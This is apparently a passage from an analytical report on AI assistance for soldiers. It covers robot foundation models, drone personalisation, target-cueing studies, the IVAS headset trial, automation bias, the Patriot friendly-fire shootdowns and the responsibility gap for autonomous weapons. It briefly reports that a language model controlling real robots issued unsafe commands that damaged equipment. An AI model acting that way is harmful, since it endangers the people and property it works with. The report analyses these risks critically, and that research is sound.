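A novelty detector is a weak defence against deception, because a good deception is designed to look familiar. Asking a person helps only if she has information the enemy hasn't also faked. A machine can fall back on a second, different kind of sensor, as it can when corrupted observations threaten its OODA loop. It can also vary its routes so that the enemy learns less from watching it. An enemy in the field has fewer chances to practise than Wang's program did, but captured equipment would provide many more. SAIL-ON's results are a poor guide to deception, because its testers changed the game without trying to make the software lose.

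### How far large pretrained models have changed the picture

When Waytowich called AI "brittle", a robot could usually do only the tasks in its training data. By late 2026 the best systems are less brittle in one important respect, because they can carry out many instructions they never trained on. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested Physical Intelligence's newer model in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training. It followed open-ended sequences of three to six instructions there much more successfully than the company's earlier models. It could also follow instructions that went against its training, such as putting dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin. These results are encouraging for situations where a robot must follow new rules, at least when someone states them.

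The model also folded shirts on a type of robot that had never done laundry, and succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced human operators, also folding shirts with that robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. For longer unfamiliar tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person coached the robot aloud one step at a time. The researchers then used the coaching to train a higher-level policy that gave the same instructions automatically, and the robot did almost as well without the coach. A soldier could teach a machine this way without a joystick.

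General-purpose language models can now control robots without any robot training. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. It succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with 19.3 per cent for the best of 40 specialised robot models. Astra did better than that model on open-ended tasks (31 per cent against 2) but worse on precise ones (4 per cent against 17). GPT-5.5, with the same controls, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, so the ability is recent and not common to all language models.

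They also disturbed the robot without telling Astra what had changed, on eight versions of a lifting task it could already do. It succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, in six with them mirrored, in four with the directions of movement reversed, and in three when every movement ended about 10 centimetres off target. In one run it noted that it had forward and backward the wrong way round. Eight trials per condition are too few for precise rates, but some runs look like the detecting and replanning that SAIL-ON aimed for. On real robots, however, Astra gave so many unsafe commands that the researchers stopped the test after it had damaged equipment.

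*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on real robot arms, with limits on how far an arm could move at once. The best scored 45 to 48 per cent, mostly for finishing part of a task within 40 actions. The stronger models could recognise a sagging arm and compensate for it. Their low scores usually came from mistakes they couldn't undo, such as launching a pen lid off the table, which correspond to a large *u* in Ross's formula. The best score doubled about every 54 days from July to October 2026, so figures from that summer are already out of date, although that pace can't last because scores can't exceed 100 per cent.

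Drones have benefited less so far. A review by Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, found that the vast majority of research on such models concerns robot arms, and work on drones is only now following. A robot arm can hold still while a large model computes its next move, but a drone in a gust needs several corrections a second. Sa, Park and colleagues favour pairing a slow model for reasoning with a fast one for controlling movement. On a patrol, the slow model might interpret the order "look behind the mosque, but stay off the roof", while a small controller like O'Connell's corrects for the wind.

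Large models have therefore made the most progress with new objects, new places and rules stated in words. They are still clumsy at tasks that need speed or precision. The tests of π0.7, Astra and the robot arms did not include an opponent trying to fool the machine.

### Fitting one soldier or working for many

Fitting a machine more closely to one soldier may make it fit the next one worse. It also takes several patrols to learn what a soldier prefers. Suppose soldiers differ in how far ahead they like a drone to fly, with an average of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres. A drone that always flies 40 metres ahead is typically wrong by 10 metres. One soldier's own choices also vary from patrol to patrol, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. If the drone instead uses the average of her last *n* choices, its typical error is 20/√*n* metres, which is 20 metres after one patrol,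 10 after four and 5 after sixteen. The personal setting is therefore worse than the general one until the drone has data from four patrols.

The best estimate combines the general setting with the soldier's own data, giving her data a weight of *n*/(*n* + 4) after *n* patrols. It starts at the general setting and moves towards hers as she completes more patrols. After four patrols the weights are equal, and the typical error is about 7 metres, lower than with either method alone.

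If the drone has learned her preference perfectly and keeps using it when a colleague takes over, its typical error for him is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 metres, which is worse than if it had learned no one's preference. Even for her, settings learned only on open farmland may be a worse guide in a forest than the average settings of soldiers who have fought in forests. The drone should therefore give personal data less weight when either the user or the surroundings change.

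The opposite approach is to pool everyone's experience. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a shared policy learned from the successes and failures of 96 robots, without human corrections. An army could collect far more data this way than any squad could alone, including data on rare events. But if half the squads want the drone 20 metres ahead and half want it 60, a shared policy that keeps it at 40 suits none of them.

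Ai and colleagues faced a similar problem because their data mixed good and bad attempts, fast and slow. Training on all of it without labels would have averaged the different ways of doing a task, so they labelled each example with its speed, quality and mistakes. They could then ask the model for fast, careful work. The resulting general model matched versions specialised in single tasks, which suggests that a model can handle many tasks without performing much worse at each. An army could in principle label examples by style in the same way and let each soldier choose one, but the experiments compared tasks and robots, not the people a robot works for.

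A single person's example can even make performance worse. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one demonstration of each task, in a different layout from the test, its success rate fell from 22.9 per cent to 17.9 per cent with images and to 12.9 per cent with a written description. They suggest that the model may have copied positions that were right only in the example. A drone that has watched one soldier land a drone on a truck could likewise copy positions that are wrong for the next truck.

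Goecks and colleagues didn't report how well a drone taught by one participant in the landing experiment would suit another, but they did ask whether the best mix of demonstration and intervention depends on the operator. Most soldiers want the same result from a landing, but they may differ on scouting distance or tolerance of risk. An army could keep skills in the shared model and each soldier's preferences in a small file that she owns and takes to the next drone. The saved skills in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* are readable programs, so a soldier joining a squad as a replacement could also read what the last operator taught the machine and delete whatever he didn't want.

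## Does AI assistance make soldiers more lethal?

Marking targets accurately in a display helps people find them faster, especially distant ones, but there is much less evidence that it helps soldiers tell an enemy from a friend or a villager. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one armies make to justify much of this equipment, which is that it will make soldiers more lethal, meaning better at finding, hitting and defeating the enemy. In the Army's main field trial of a combat headset, soldiers shot worse with the headset than without it, though that headset had no AI target cueing.

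### Five things to measure

Lethality combines several abilities, and researchers can measure each one separately:

- **Detection** is the share of enemies that a soldier notices.
- **Identification** is how often she correctly judges whether someone is an enemy, a friend or neither.
- **Time to engage** is how long she takes to fire after an enemy appears.
- **Hits** are the share of enemies she fires at and strikes.
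- **Wrong engagements** are the occasions when she fires at friendly troops or civilians.

A box around the figure on the roof helps the squad leader detect him, but she still has to identify him, and the box doesn't improve her aim.

Suppose a squad notices 80 per cent of enemy soldiers, correctly identifies 90 per cent of those, fires in time at 70 per cent of the ones it has identified, and hits half of those it fires at. It hits

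0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 25 per cent

of the enemy. Target cueing that raised detection to 100 per cent would lift the total to about 32 per cent. But if the display also made aiming harder, so that the squad hit only 40 per cent of those it fired at, the total would fall back to 25 per cent. A tool can therefore do its own job perfectly and leave the squad no more lethal.

### Why more hits can come with more mistakes

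That calculation leaves out wrong engagements. A soldier can hit more enemies by recognising them better, or simply by firing on weaker evidence. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which measures how well a person can tell enemies from everyone else as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is the share of enemies she fires at, the false-alarm rate is the share of other people she fires at, and *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. The criterion is a separate measure of how much evidence she wants before she fires.

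| Soldier | Enemies she fires at | Other people she fires at |
|---|---|---|
| *d′* = 2, balanced criterion | 84% | 16% |
| *d′* = 2, fires more readily | 93% | 31% |
| *d′* = 3, balanced criterion | 93% | 7% |

The hit rate rises from 84 to 93 per cent whether soldiers fire more readily or see better. But firing more readily almost doubles the number of wrong engagements, while seeing better cuts it by more than half. Researchers can't distinguish the two effects if they count only hits in a trial.

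People do change their criterion for firing without getting better or worse at telling friends from enemies. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) had 30 people play a foot soldier in a modified shooting game. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. In some rounds, the researchers gave two of the twenty figures one feature from the other side, such as a friend in the enemy's uniform colour. Participants remained equally good at telling the sides apart, but they became slightly readier to fire when some enemies looked partly like friends, and much more cautious when some friends looked partly like enemies. The participants were laboratory staff, students and other people recruited locally, so trained soldiers might react differently.

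### The IVAS headset

The IVAS headset was the Army's most expensive attempt to make foot soldiers more lethal with a display. In 2018 the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Army intended to equip more than 100,000 close-combat soldiers with a single system for training, rehearsing and fighting. The headset combined a see-through display with thermal and low-light sensors, a compass and a map showing the positions of other soldiers. It could also show the view from a soldier's rifle sight, so she could aim without putting her eye to the weapon.

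Problems with IVAS were reported before the main trial. Janes described software that sometimes crashed the system, a humidity problem in one component, and plans to narrow the display's field of view from 80 to 70 degrees. In January 2022, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft $22 Billion Army Goggles Still Aren’t Combat-Ready* (2022) quoted the Pentagon's test office as finding that IVAS had not yet been shown to work as "a fighting goggle".

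#### The 2022 trial

The test office, DOT&E, summarised the main trial in *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, part of its annual report. In May and June 2022, an infantry company at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and by night, with both sets of equipment. They shot individually from a fixed position, then while moving in pairs, then while moving as a squad.

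The company carried out its missions more successfully with its usual equipment. On the range for pairs, soldiers wearing IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. The public summary doesn't include the size of these differences or any results for the other two ranges. The mission comparison covers only one company and three missions, so luck or practice could have affected it. DOT&E also found that the soldiers preferred their existing night-vision goggles and chest-worn map and communications device to IVAS.

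Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headache, nausea, neck strain or tunnel vision. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test* (2022) adds that more than 80 per cent of those with discomfort had symptoms within three hours, so symptoms could worsen during a 72-hour mission.

#### What failed

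Most of the complaints were about the headset's display and fit, including its bulk, poor image, weak performance in low light and limited peripheral vision. Better software would not have relieved neck strain, but reliability was partly a software problem. A year after the trial, DOT&E reported that Microsoft had changed the software to make the headsets more reliable and the hardware to improve the view in low light.

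The causes of two complaints are less clear. Soldiers said they could not tell friend from foe, possibly because the night image was blurred or because position markers on the map were wrong. They also had difficulty shooting, possibly because the headset was bulky or because of its connection to the rifle sight.

DOT&E's description of IVAS mentions no software that recognises targets, so the trial can't show whether AI target cueing works. It does show problems that such software would have to overcome, since a correct box around the man on the roof is of little use to a squad leader who feels sick and can't see the alley beside her. To isolate the effect of AI, the Army would have to compare soldiers wearing the headset with the marks on, soldiers wearing it with the marks off, and soldiers without it.

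#### Later versions and cancellation

The Army bought about 5,000 headsets of version 1.0 and 5,000 of version 1.1, which had an improved low-light sensor. It never put version 1.1 through an operational test, which uses ordinary soldiers in realistic conditions. Version 1.2 had a redesigned display with a narrower, 60-degree field of view. Two infantry squads tried it in August 2024, but DOT&E said the programme's own events that year were not meant to represent operational conditions.

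Accounts of IVAS 1.2 conflict. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* says it did not adequately fix the poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet. An Army spokesperson, quoted in Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*, said the Army had improved the sensor and reliability sufficiently but couldn't afford to produce the headset at scale. An operational assessment planned for April 2025 could have helped settle this. The Army cancelled it, transferred Microsoft's contract to Anduril, and decided not to test, produce or field any version of IVAS, as DOT&E later reported. By then the programme, which SBMC has replaced, had cost about $1.8 billion.

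The Army had asked for soldiers' opinions throughout. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that testers surveyed soldiers and used the answers to change the headset. But the programme had not defined a minimum level of soldier acceptance, so even very poor ratings couldn't trigger a decision to stop.

### Marks that point to a real target

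Laboratory studies can test the marks without the discomfort and the broken software. The most favourable result comes from Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*. Soldiers sat at a screen and steered a simulated thermal sensor across an arc of people standing on open ground. One person in each scene held a rifle, and the soldiers had 60 seconds to find him. They had no help on some trials, and on others a marker pointed at the armed man or missed him by 1, 3 or 5 degrees. The researchers analysed results from 29 soldiers, who each did 150 trials.

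| At the longest range | No marker | Exact marker | 1° off | 3° off | 5° off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the armed man in time | 71% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Average time saved | – | 21 s | 18 s | 13 s | 13 s |

Even the least accurate marker helped considerably. Crowding made searching without a marker much harder, and soldiers succeeded only 39 per cent of the time when people were half a metre apart at the longest range.

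On a street, an error of 5 degrees at 300 metres puts the marker about 26 metres to one side, perhaps over another house. The soldiers in the experiment could cope with this because they knew that one armed man was always present, and the marker was always somewhere near him, whereas a squad leader doesn't know whether there is anyone to find.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how often soldiers would engage the wrong person. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the soldier aimed within 1.35 degrees of the armed man. At 300 metres that is about 7 metres, so in a dense crowd a soldier could have aimed at any of more than two dozen unarmed people and still been marked correct.

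### Why most marks may be wrong

Graybeal's markers never appeared unless there was a real target. On a patrol they will, and they may easily outnumber the correct ones. Suppose 1,000 people live in and around the village and ten of them are armed. The software marks 95 per cent of armed people, and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the others. It will produce

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct marks and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false ones.

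Only 9.5 of the 59 marks, or 16 per cent, are correct. Software that a supplier could truthfully advertise as 95 per cent accurate would still put five out of six marks on unarmed people.

As with the drone's novelty detector, false alarms outnumber correct ones because the software is looking for something rare. If the villagers had fled and half of the 1,000 people were armed, 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. So a test on a range full of enemy figures is a poor guide to how the software will perform in a village.

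To make half the marks in the village correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent. They could also require a second sensor to agree before a mark appears. If the second sensor were equally good and made its mistakes independently, the marks would be right 78 per cent of the time, though the software would find nine armed people instead of nine or ten. In practice the two sensors would often make the same mistakes, because a man carrying a long broom looks armed on both an ordinary camera and a thermal one.

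The marks are still useful for deciding where to look. A marked person has a 16 per cent chance of being armed, compared with 1 per cent for a random villager and about one in 1,900 for an unmarked person. But being armed doesn't make someone an enemy. If four of the ten armed people are farmers guarding their animals, only about one marked person in ten is an enemy.

### What false marks do to a search

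False marks can make people worse at finding real targets. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, asked 140 civilians to click on every tank in a series of still pictures. Icons marked the tanks with a reliability that varied from 25 to 100 per cent. The system's mistakes were tanks without icons for some participants and tank icons over houses for others.

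When icons were missing, people searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves, so they never missed more tanks than they did without any help. Even a fairly small number of false icons, however, made people miss more tanks than they did with no icons, although every real tank was marked. Overall, people with false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. They also spent less time on each picture as the number of false icons increased, apparently because they gave up.

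In the village example, only 16 per cent of marks are right, which is worse than the least reliable system in this experiment. Soldiers in danger would presumably try harder than students working for course credit or online workers earning $3. Monfort and colleagues expect this effort to tire them out over a long operation.

Participants trusted the two kinds of system about equally, so they seem not to have noticed how much the false icons hurt their performance. This matters because some sensors under development let the user choose how readily the software marks a target. A squad leader who fears missing a gunman would naturally turn the setting up, and might then miss him among the false marks. Software that learned her preferred setting would repeat the mistake automatically.

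*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022), a study with soldiers, found less harm, but also little benefit. It analysed data from 40 men on active duty who guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. On each trial, a simulated soldier walked towards them among civilians, and they had to shoot him or let him pass, depending on his camouflage pattern. They also had to report a civilian who appeared at a window. The display put a yellow box around the approaching soldier, gave him a soft yellow glow, or left him unmarked. It also wrongly marked three or four of the roughly ten civilians in view, so only about one in four or five marks was on the soldier.

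Neither kind of mark helped participants notice the soldier sooner or significantly changed how often they mistook a friend for an enemy. With the box, they let him come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres compared with 27.7 metres without marks. They found the glow more frustrating than no marks, although the researchers had hoped it would be less distracting, and several said it hurt their eyes.

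Gardony and colleagues suggest two reasons why the marks made so little difference. The soldier could appear in only four places, so he was easy to find without help, and the box did not show which side he was on, which was the difficult part. Participants shot 31 per cent of the friendly soldiers and let 15 per cent of the enemies pass. Many of these mistakes came from uniforms that the researchers had blended until they were nearly impossible to tell apart.

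### Software that helps decide who is an enemy

The next step is for the display to estimate whether a person is a threat. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) added this to the checkpoint task. Above the box, participants saw either a bar or a row of ten dots that filled up to show how likely the approaching soldier was to be an enemy. Seven filled dots meant a 70 per cent chance. The estimate changed constantly and became more accurate as the soldier came closer. The researchers expected the display to reduce mistakes, especially with the dots, because people understand "7 out of 10" more easily than a percentage.

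Among the 29 soldiers in the analysis, there was little evidence that showing the estimates as either dots or a bar reduced mistakes overall. The estimates also seemed to make participants less cautious about calling someone an enemy. When a soldier in a clear uniform started from farther away, participants who saw only the box were more careful about calling him an enemy than about calling him a friend, and about 18 per cent of their "enemy" judgements were wrong. With the dots, about 33 per cent were wrong. The paper gives 39 per cent for the bar, but with an uncertainty range of 1 to 22 per cent, so one of those numbers must be a misprint. The ranges for the box and the dots overlap, so the difference between them is a reason for concern but not a firm finding.

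Gardony and colleagues interpret this as a sign that soldiers trust the software more when they can't see well themselves. That would be sensible if it were more accurate than they were at a distance, but in this experiment its estimates were least accurate when the soldier was farthest away.

Electronic identification instead recognises one's own side. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an experiment in which 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets. They wore goggles that dimmed their vision to different degrees, and their rifles carried an identification system that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. Reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets they shot at, and the size of the effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many enemies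 they missed, so an evaluation that counted only enemies would have found little difference between the two reliability levels.

Systems that detect a transmitter carried by friendly soldiers cannot tell civilians from enemies, because neither would send the expected signal. An enemy could also interfere with the signals. The Congressional Research Service warns that someone who gained control of a headset network could make it misidentify people, causing soldiers to fire on their own side or on civilians.

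### Guided drones and rifle sights

In Ukraine, the clearest effect of AI has probably been to help attack drones hit their targets more often. Jamming, hills or buildings often cut a small drone's radio link to its pilot in the last part of its flight. Guidance software lets the pilot select a target on the screen, and the drone then tracks the target's image and steers itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of such attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

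This is a field estimate, not a controlled comparison, and the pilots, drones and jamming probably differed between the two groups. But the effect is large and the mechanism is simple, so much of it is likely to be real. The estimate covers whether the drone reaches the target the pilot selected, but doesn't measure whether he selected correctly. If the link fails after he selects a target, he also can't call the drone off when a child walks into view.

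Computerised rifle sights also mainly help soldiers hit their targets. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes one that tracks a target the soldier has chosen and delays the shot until the rifle is aligned. American and British forces have bought it mainly to shoot at small drones. It suits that use because drones are small and fast, and a soldier is unlikely to mistake one for a villager. Against the man on the roof, the sight would improve the soldier's aim equally whether or not the decision to shoot was correct.

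### Does precision spare people?

Supporters of AI assistance argue that soldiers who identify people more accurately will kill fewer civilians and fewer of their own side. Mistaken identity is a serious problem. Bryant and Smith cite estimates that friendly fire caused 10 to 15 per cent of Allied casualties in the two world wars, and nearly 80 per cent of British casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. The Gulf War figure is high partly because the Iraqis inflicted so few casualties. Firing on the wrong people also makes an army less effective afterwards, because soldiers lose confidence in their leaders and hesitate to use supporting weapons.

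The live-fire experiment supports this argument for electronic identification of friendly troops. The support is weak for AI that judges strangers by their appearance. The display did not clearly reduce mistaken shootings in either of Gardony's experiments, and Graybeal's markers helped soldiers find a man the researchers had already identified as the target.

Critics answer that soldiers who can engage faster will make more mistakes. Bryant and Smith note that modern weapons can already reach targets at distances where nobody can identify them. Comparing Gardony's two experiments also gives the critics some support. In 2022, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average to decide, and misjudged 6.6 per cent of the clearest uniforms. The 2024 experiment added points and a small risk that the enemy would fire first. The average time fell to 3.3 seconds, and the error rate for the clearest uniforms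 rose to about 27 per cent. The participants, the side task and the statistical methods also changed, so speed may not explain the whole increase.

Suppose the squad leader in the village checks all 59 marked people herself. If she is wrong 6.6 per cent of the time, she will judge about 12 of them to be armed, and 73 per cent of those will actually be armed. If she hurries and is wrong 27 per cent of the time, she will judge about 20 to be armed, and only 34 per cent of those will be.

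Faster engagement can also increase total harm even if each decision gets better. If a unit attacks 20 targets a week and 10 per cent are mistakes, it makes two mistakes a week. If AI halves the error rate but lets the unit attack 60 targets a week, it makes three. Supporters of AI assistance can reply that the war might then end sooner, or that the unit would otherwise have used artillery, which could kill more bystanders. Neither claim follows from a hit rate, and the experiments on marks and displays can't test either one.

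Graybeal's markers saved 13 to 21 seconds at long range, and that time could also spare people. The squad leader could use it to watch the man on the roof, and might hold her fire if she saw him pick up a wrench. But if her commander judges her by how soon she fires after a mark appears, she has a reason not to wait.

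## Human control and responsibility

When software highlights a figure and a soldier fires at it, her approval is a real decision if she is able to refuse, has some evidence of her own and time to weigh it, and would act differently if that evidence contradicted the software. If she would have fired at anyone the software highlighted, the software selected the target and she only carried out that selection, even though she pulled the trigger.

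An exercise could measure the last of these conditions. Suppose the display shows a squad leader 100 correct marks on enemies and 100 false marks on villagers. If she fires at 95 of the enemies and 10 of the villagers, she is mostly using her own judgement. If she fires at as many enemies but 90 of the villagers, the software's marks in effect determine whom she shoots at, even though she pulls the trigger each time.

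### In, on and out of the loop

Armies usually describe human control with three terms. With a person in the loop, a weapon cannot attack until the person approves the target. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while the person watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active. A soldier who is formally in the loop can still lose track of what the machine is doing.

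Suppose a private turns a corner in a village and his display highlights a figure in a doorway. If the figure is an enemy, the private has about three seconds before the man shoots. He needs one second to find the figure and another to aim, which leaves one second to judge who it is. The private is in the loop, because his weapon fires only if he pulls the trigger. One second is enough for a real decision if he sees a raised rifle, but if he sees a man in shadow holding something long, he has to rely almost entirely on the highlight.

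If the private has an armed robot beside him, he may be in the loop, where the robot waits for his approval, or on the loop, where it fires after three seconds unless he presses a button. He has equally little time in both cases, but the result differs when he can't decide. Suppose he reaches a judgement in time for 40 per cent of the marks, and the marks are as poor as in the earlier village example, where about 50 of the 59 marked people were unarmed. For the other 60 per cent, the robot that needs approval fires at nobody, while the robot that needs a veto fires at about 30 unarmed people and six armed ones. Requiring approval protects the 30 but leaves the six free to shoot. The protection disappears if the private habitually approves whenever he is unsure.

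People can also make the main decision long before anyone sees a target. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had listed as a suspected militant. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the officer who set that level decided many cases at once and left much less for whoever later approved each name to decide.

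Staffing has shifted in a similar way. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American corps using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which helps find and identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. If both handled the same number of targets, each target would get about a hundredth of the human attention it got in 2003.

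### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. A soldier makes an error of omission if she overlooks a gunman because the software didn't mark him, and an error of commission if she shoots a man the software marked even though she can see he is holding a wrench.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified a target on their own. Most then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and everyone could change their answer. The researchers varied how thoroughly they said the AI had been tested or the analyst trained. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among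 those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore move soldiers from distrusting AI to trusting it too much.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust was better calibrated, and they were less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason, because the public had done the experiment at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience with chatbots. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the 12-minute survey, which earned them a little course credit. The experiment also didn't test how people respond when they are tired or under fire.

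Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys of military personnel that support the same conclusion. Some groups trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how armies should use and oversee it. However, what people say about oversight may differ from what they do when they have only one second left to decide.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, the Army psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used either a paper checklist or an electronic one with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, the crews with the electronic checklist followed them more often, and they also talked less before acting. A squad leader with a display that presents its output as certain might likewise not ask her drone operator what he can see. Hay says it is still unknown how much automation bias affects Army units under combat stress, and he wants the Army to study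 it in realistic exercises with tired soldiers.

He also thinks career concerns may encourage the bias. A commander who follows his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, but one who followed the AI can say he used the best tool available.

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. So simply telling soldiers to doubt the software would not be safe either.

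### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too general, and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked the usual links to the wider air picture. The Army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

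On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer apparently believed that someone still had to decide whether to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

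The crew facing the Tornado had 20 times as long as the private in the doorway, but the extra time helped little because they had almost no independent evidence to check. The missiles they were looking for were also rare. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war and nine missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system had misclassified one flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms, nearly half as many as the real missiles.

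John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot missile system for decades. In 2017 he argued that having a person in or on the loop does not guarantee control, because people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely requires them to act. In his view, they need expertise and current situational awareness to overrule it, and crews who mostly practise routine drills don't acquire either.

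### Why a more reliable system can be more dangerous

In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Anthony Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, examines this problem for the Army's new command systems. He draws on a 2021 book by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argued that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People keep checking a system when they often see it fail. When failures become rare, their attention drifts and their skills fade, so they are less able to catch the failures that remain. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, supports this. In the experiments it covered, people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

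Whether the better system is actually more dangerous depends on how much less people check. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of its outputs a soldier checks and *d* the share of errors she catches when she checks, then the share of outputs that are wrong and get past her is

*e*(1 − *cd*).

Suppose the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the soldier checks 80 per cent of its outputs and catches 90 per cent of the errors in those she checks. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 28 of these get past her. Engineers then cut the error rate to 4 per cent, but she becomes less vigilant and checks only 10 per cent of outputs. Now 40 outputs are wrong and about 36 get past her, which is more than before the software improved. If the engineers had cut the error rate to 2 per cent, only about 18 errors would have got past her. With an error rate below 2.8 per cent, fewer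 errors would get past her than with the original software, even if she checked nothing.

The paradox therefore applies to systems that are reliable enough to make people less vigilant but still need supervision. Target cueing in a village probably falls in that range for now. The danger returns for better systems if the enemy finds a way to cause errors, because *e* then rises suddenly while *c* stays low.

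#### Judging the whole system's fit

Pfaff proposes judging whether the people, software, data and procedures together fit the environment they work in. He borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying the type of vehicle in a picture, has a right answer, and Pfaff thinks reliability is a reasonable standard for software that solves puzzles. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends, has no answer that anyone can verify beforehand, so a plan that fails may still have been the best one available.

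He assesses fit in three parts. Representational fit is how well the system finds and presents relevant information without overloading people, including whether the patrol's squad leader can see at a glance that the ditch is flooded. Inferential fit is whether people and software together reach plausible explanations that suit the situation, for example that the street is empty because someone has warned the residents. Adaptive fit is whether these explanations lead to timely decisions and the results change the system's picture of the village. Commanders would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for drift.

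This would catch some failures that an accuracy score misses. The Patriot's radar was tracking a real object, but the battery was poorly suited to its surroundings because its software and training were designed for heavy missile attacks, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

But Pfaff's commentary gives no scale or threshold for any of the three, so two commanders could disagree about whether the same unit's fit is good enough. The people who judge the fit are also those whose attention and skills he expects to decline. He compares trust in the system to trust in one's senses, observing that predators don't have to catch all the prey they chase. That standard is reasonable for plans, since a unit can recover from a mediocre one, but not for decisions to shoot, because a soldier who shoots the wrong person can't correct the mistake in the next cycle.

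Many cases also combine a puzzle, such as whether a man on a roof is holding a rifle, with a mystery, such as whether he means to use it. A target cueing system would need a low error rate for the puzzle and a good fit for the mystery.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets, because nobody could fairly answer for the people they kill. His argument has six steps:

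1. A war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. For a death caused by an autonomous weapon, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the weapon itself.
3. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned behaviour they could not have predicted.
4. The commander is not responsible, because he could neither control nor predict which targets it chose.
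5. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Nobody is responsible, so using the weapon is wrong.

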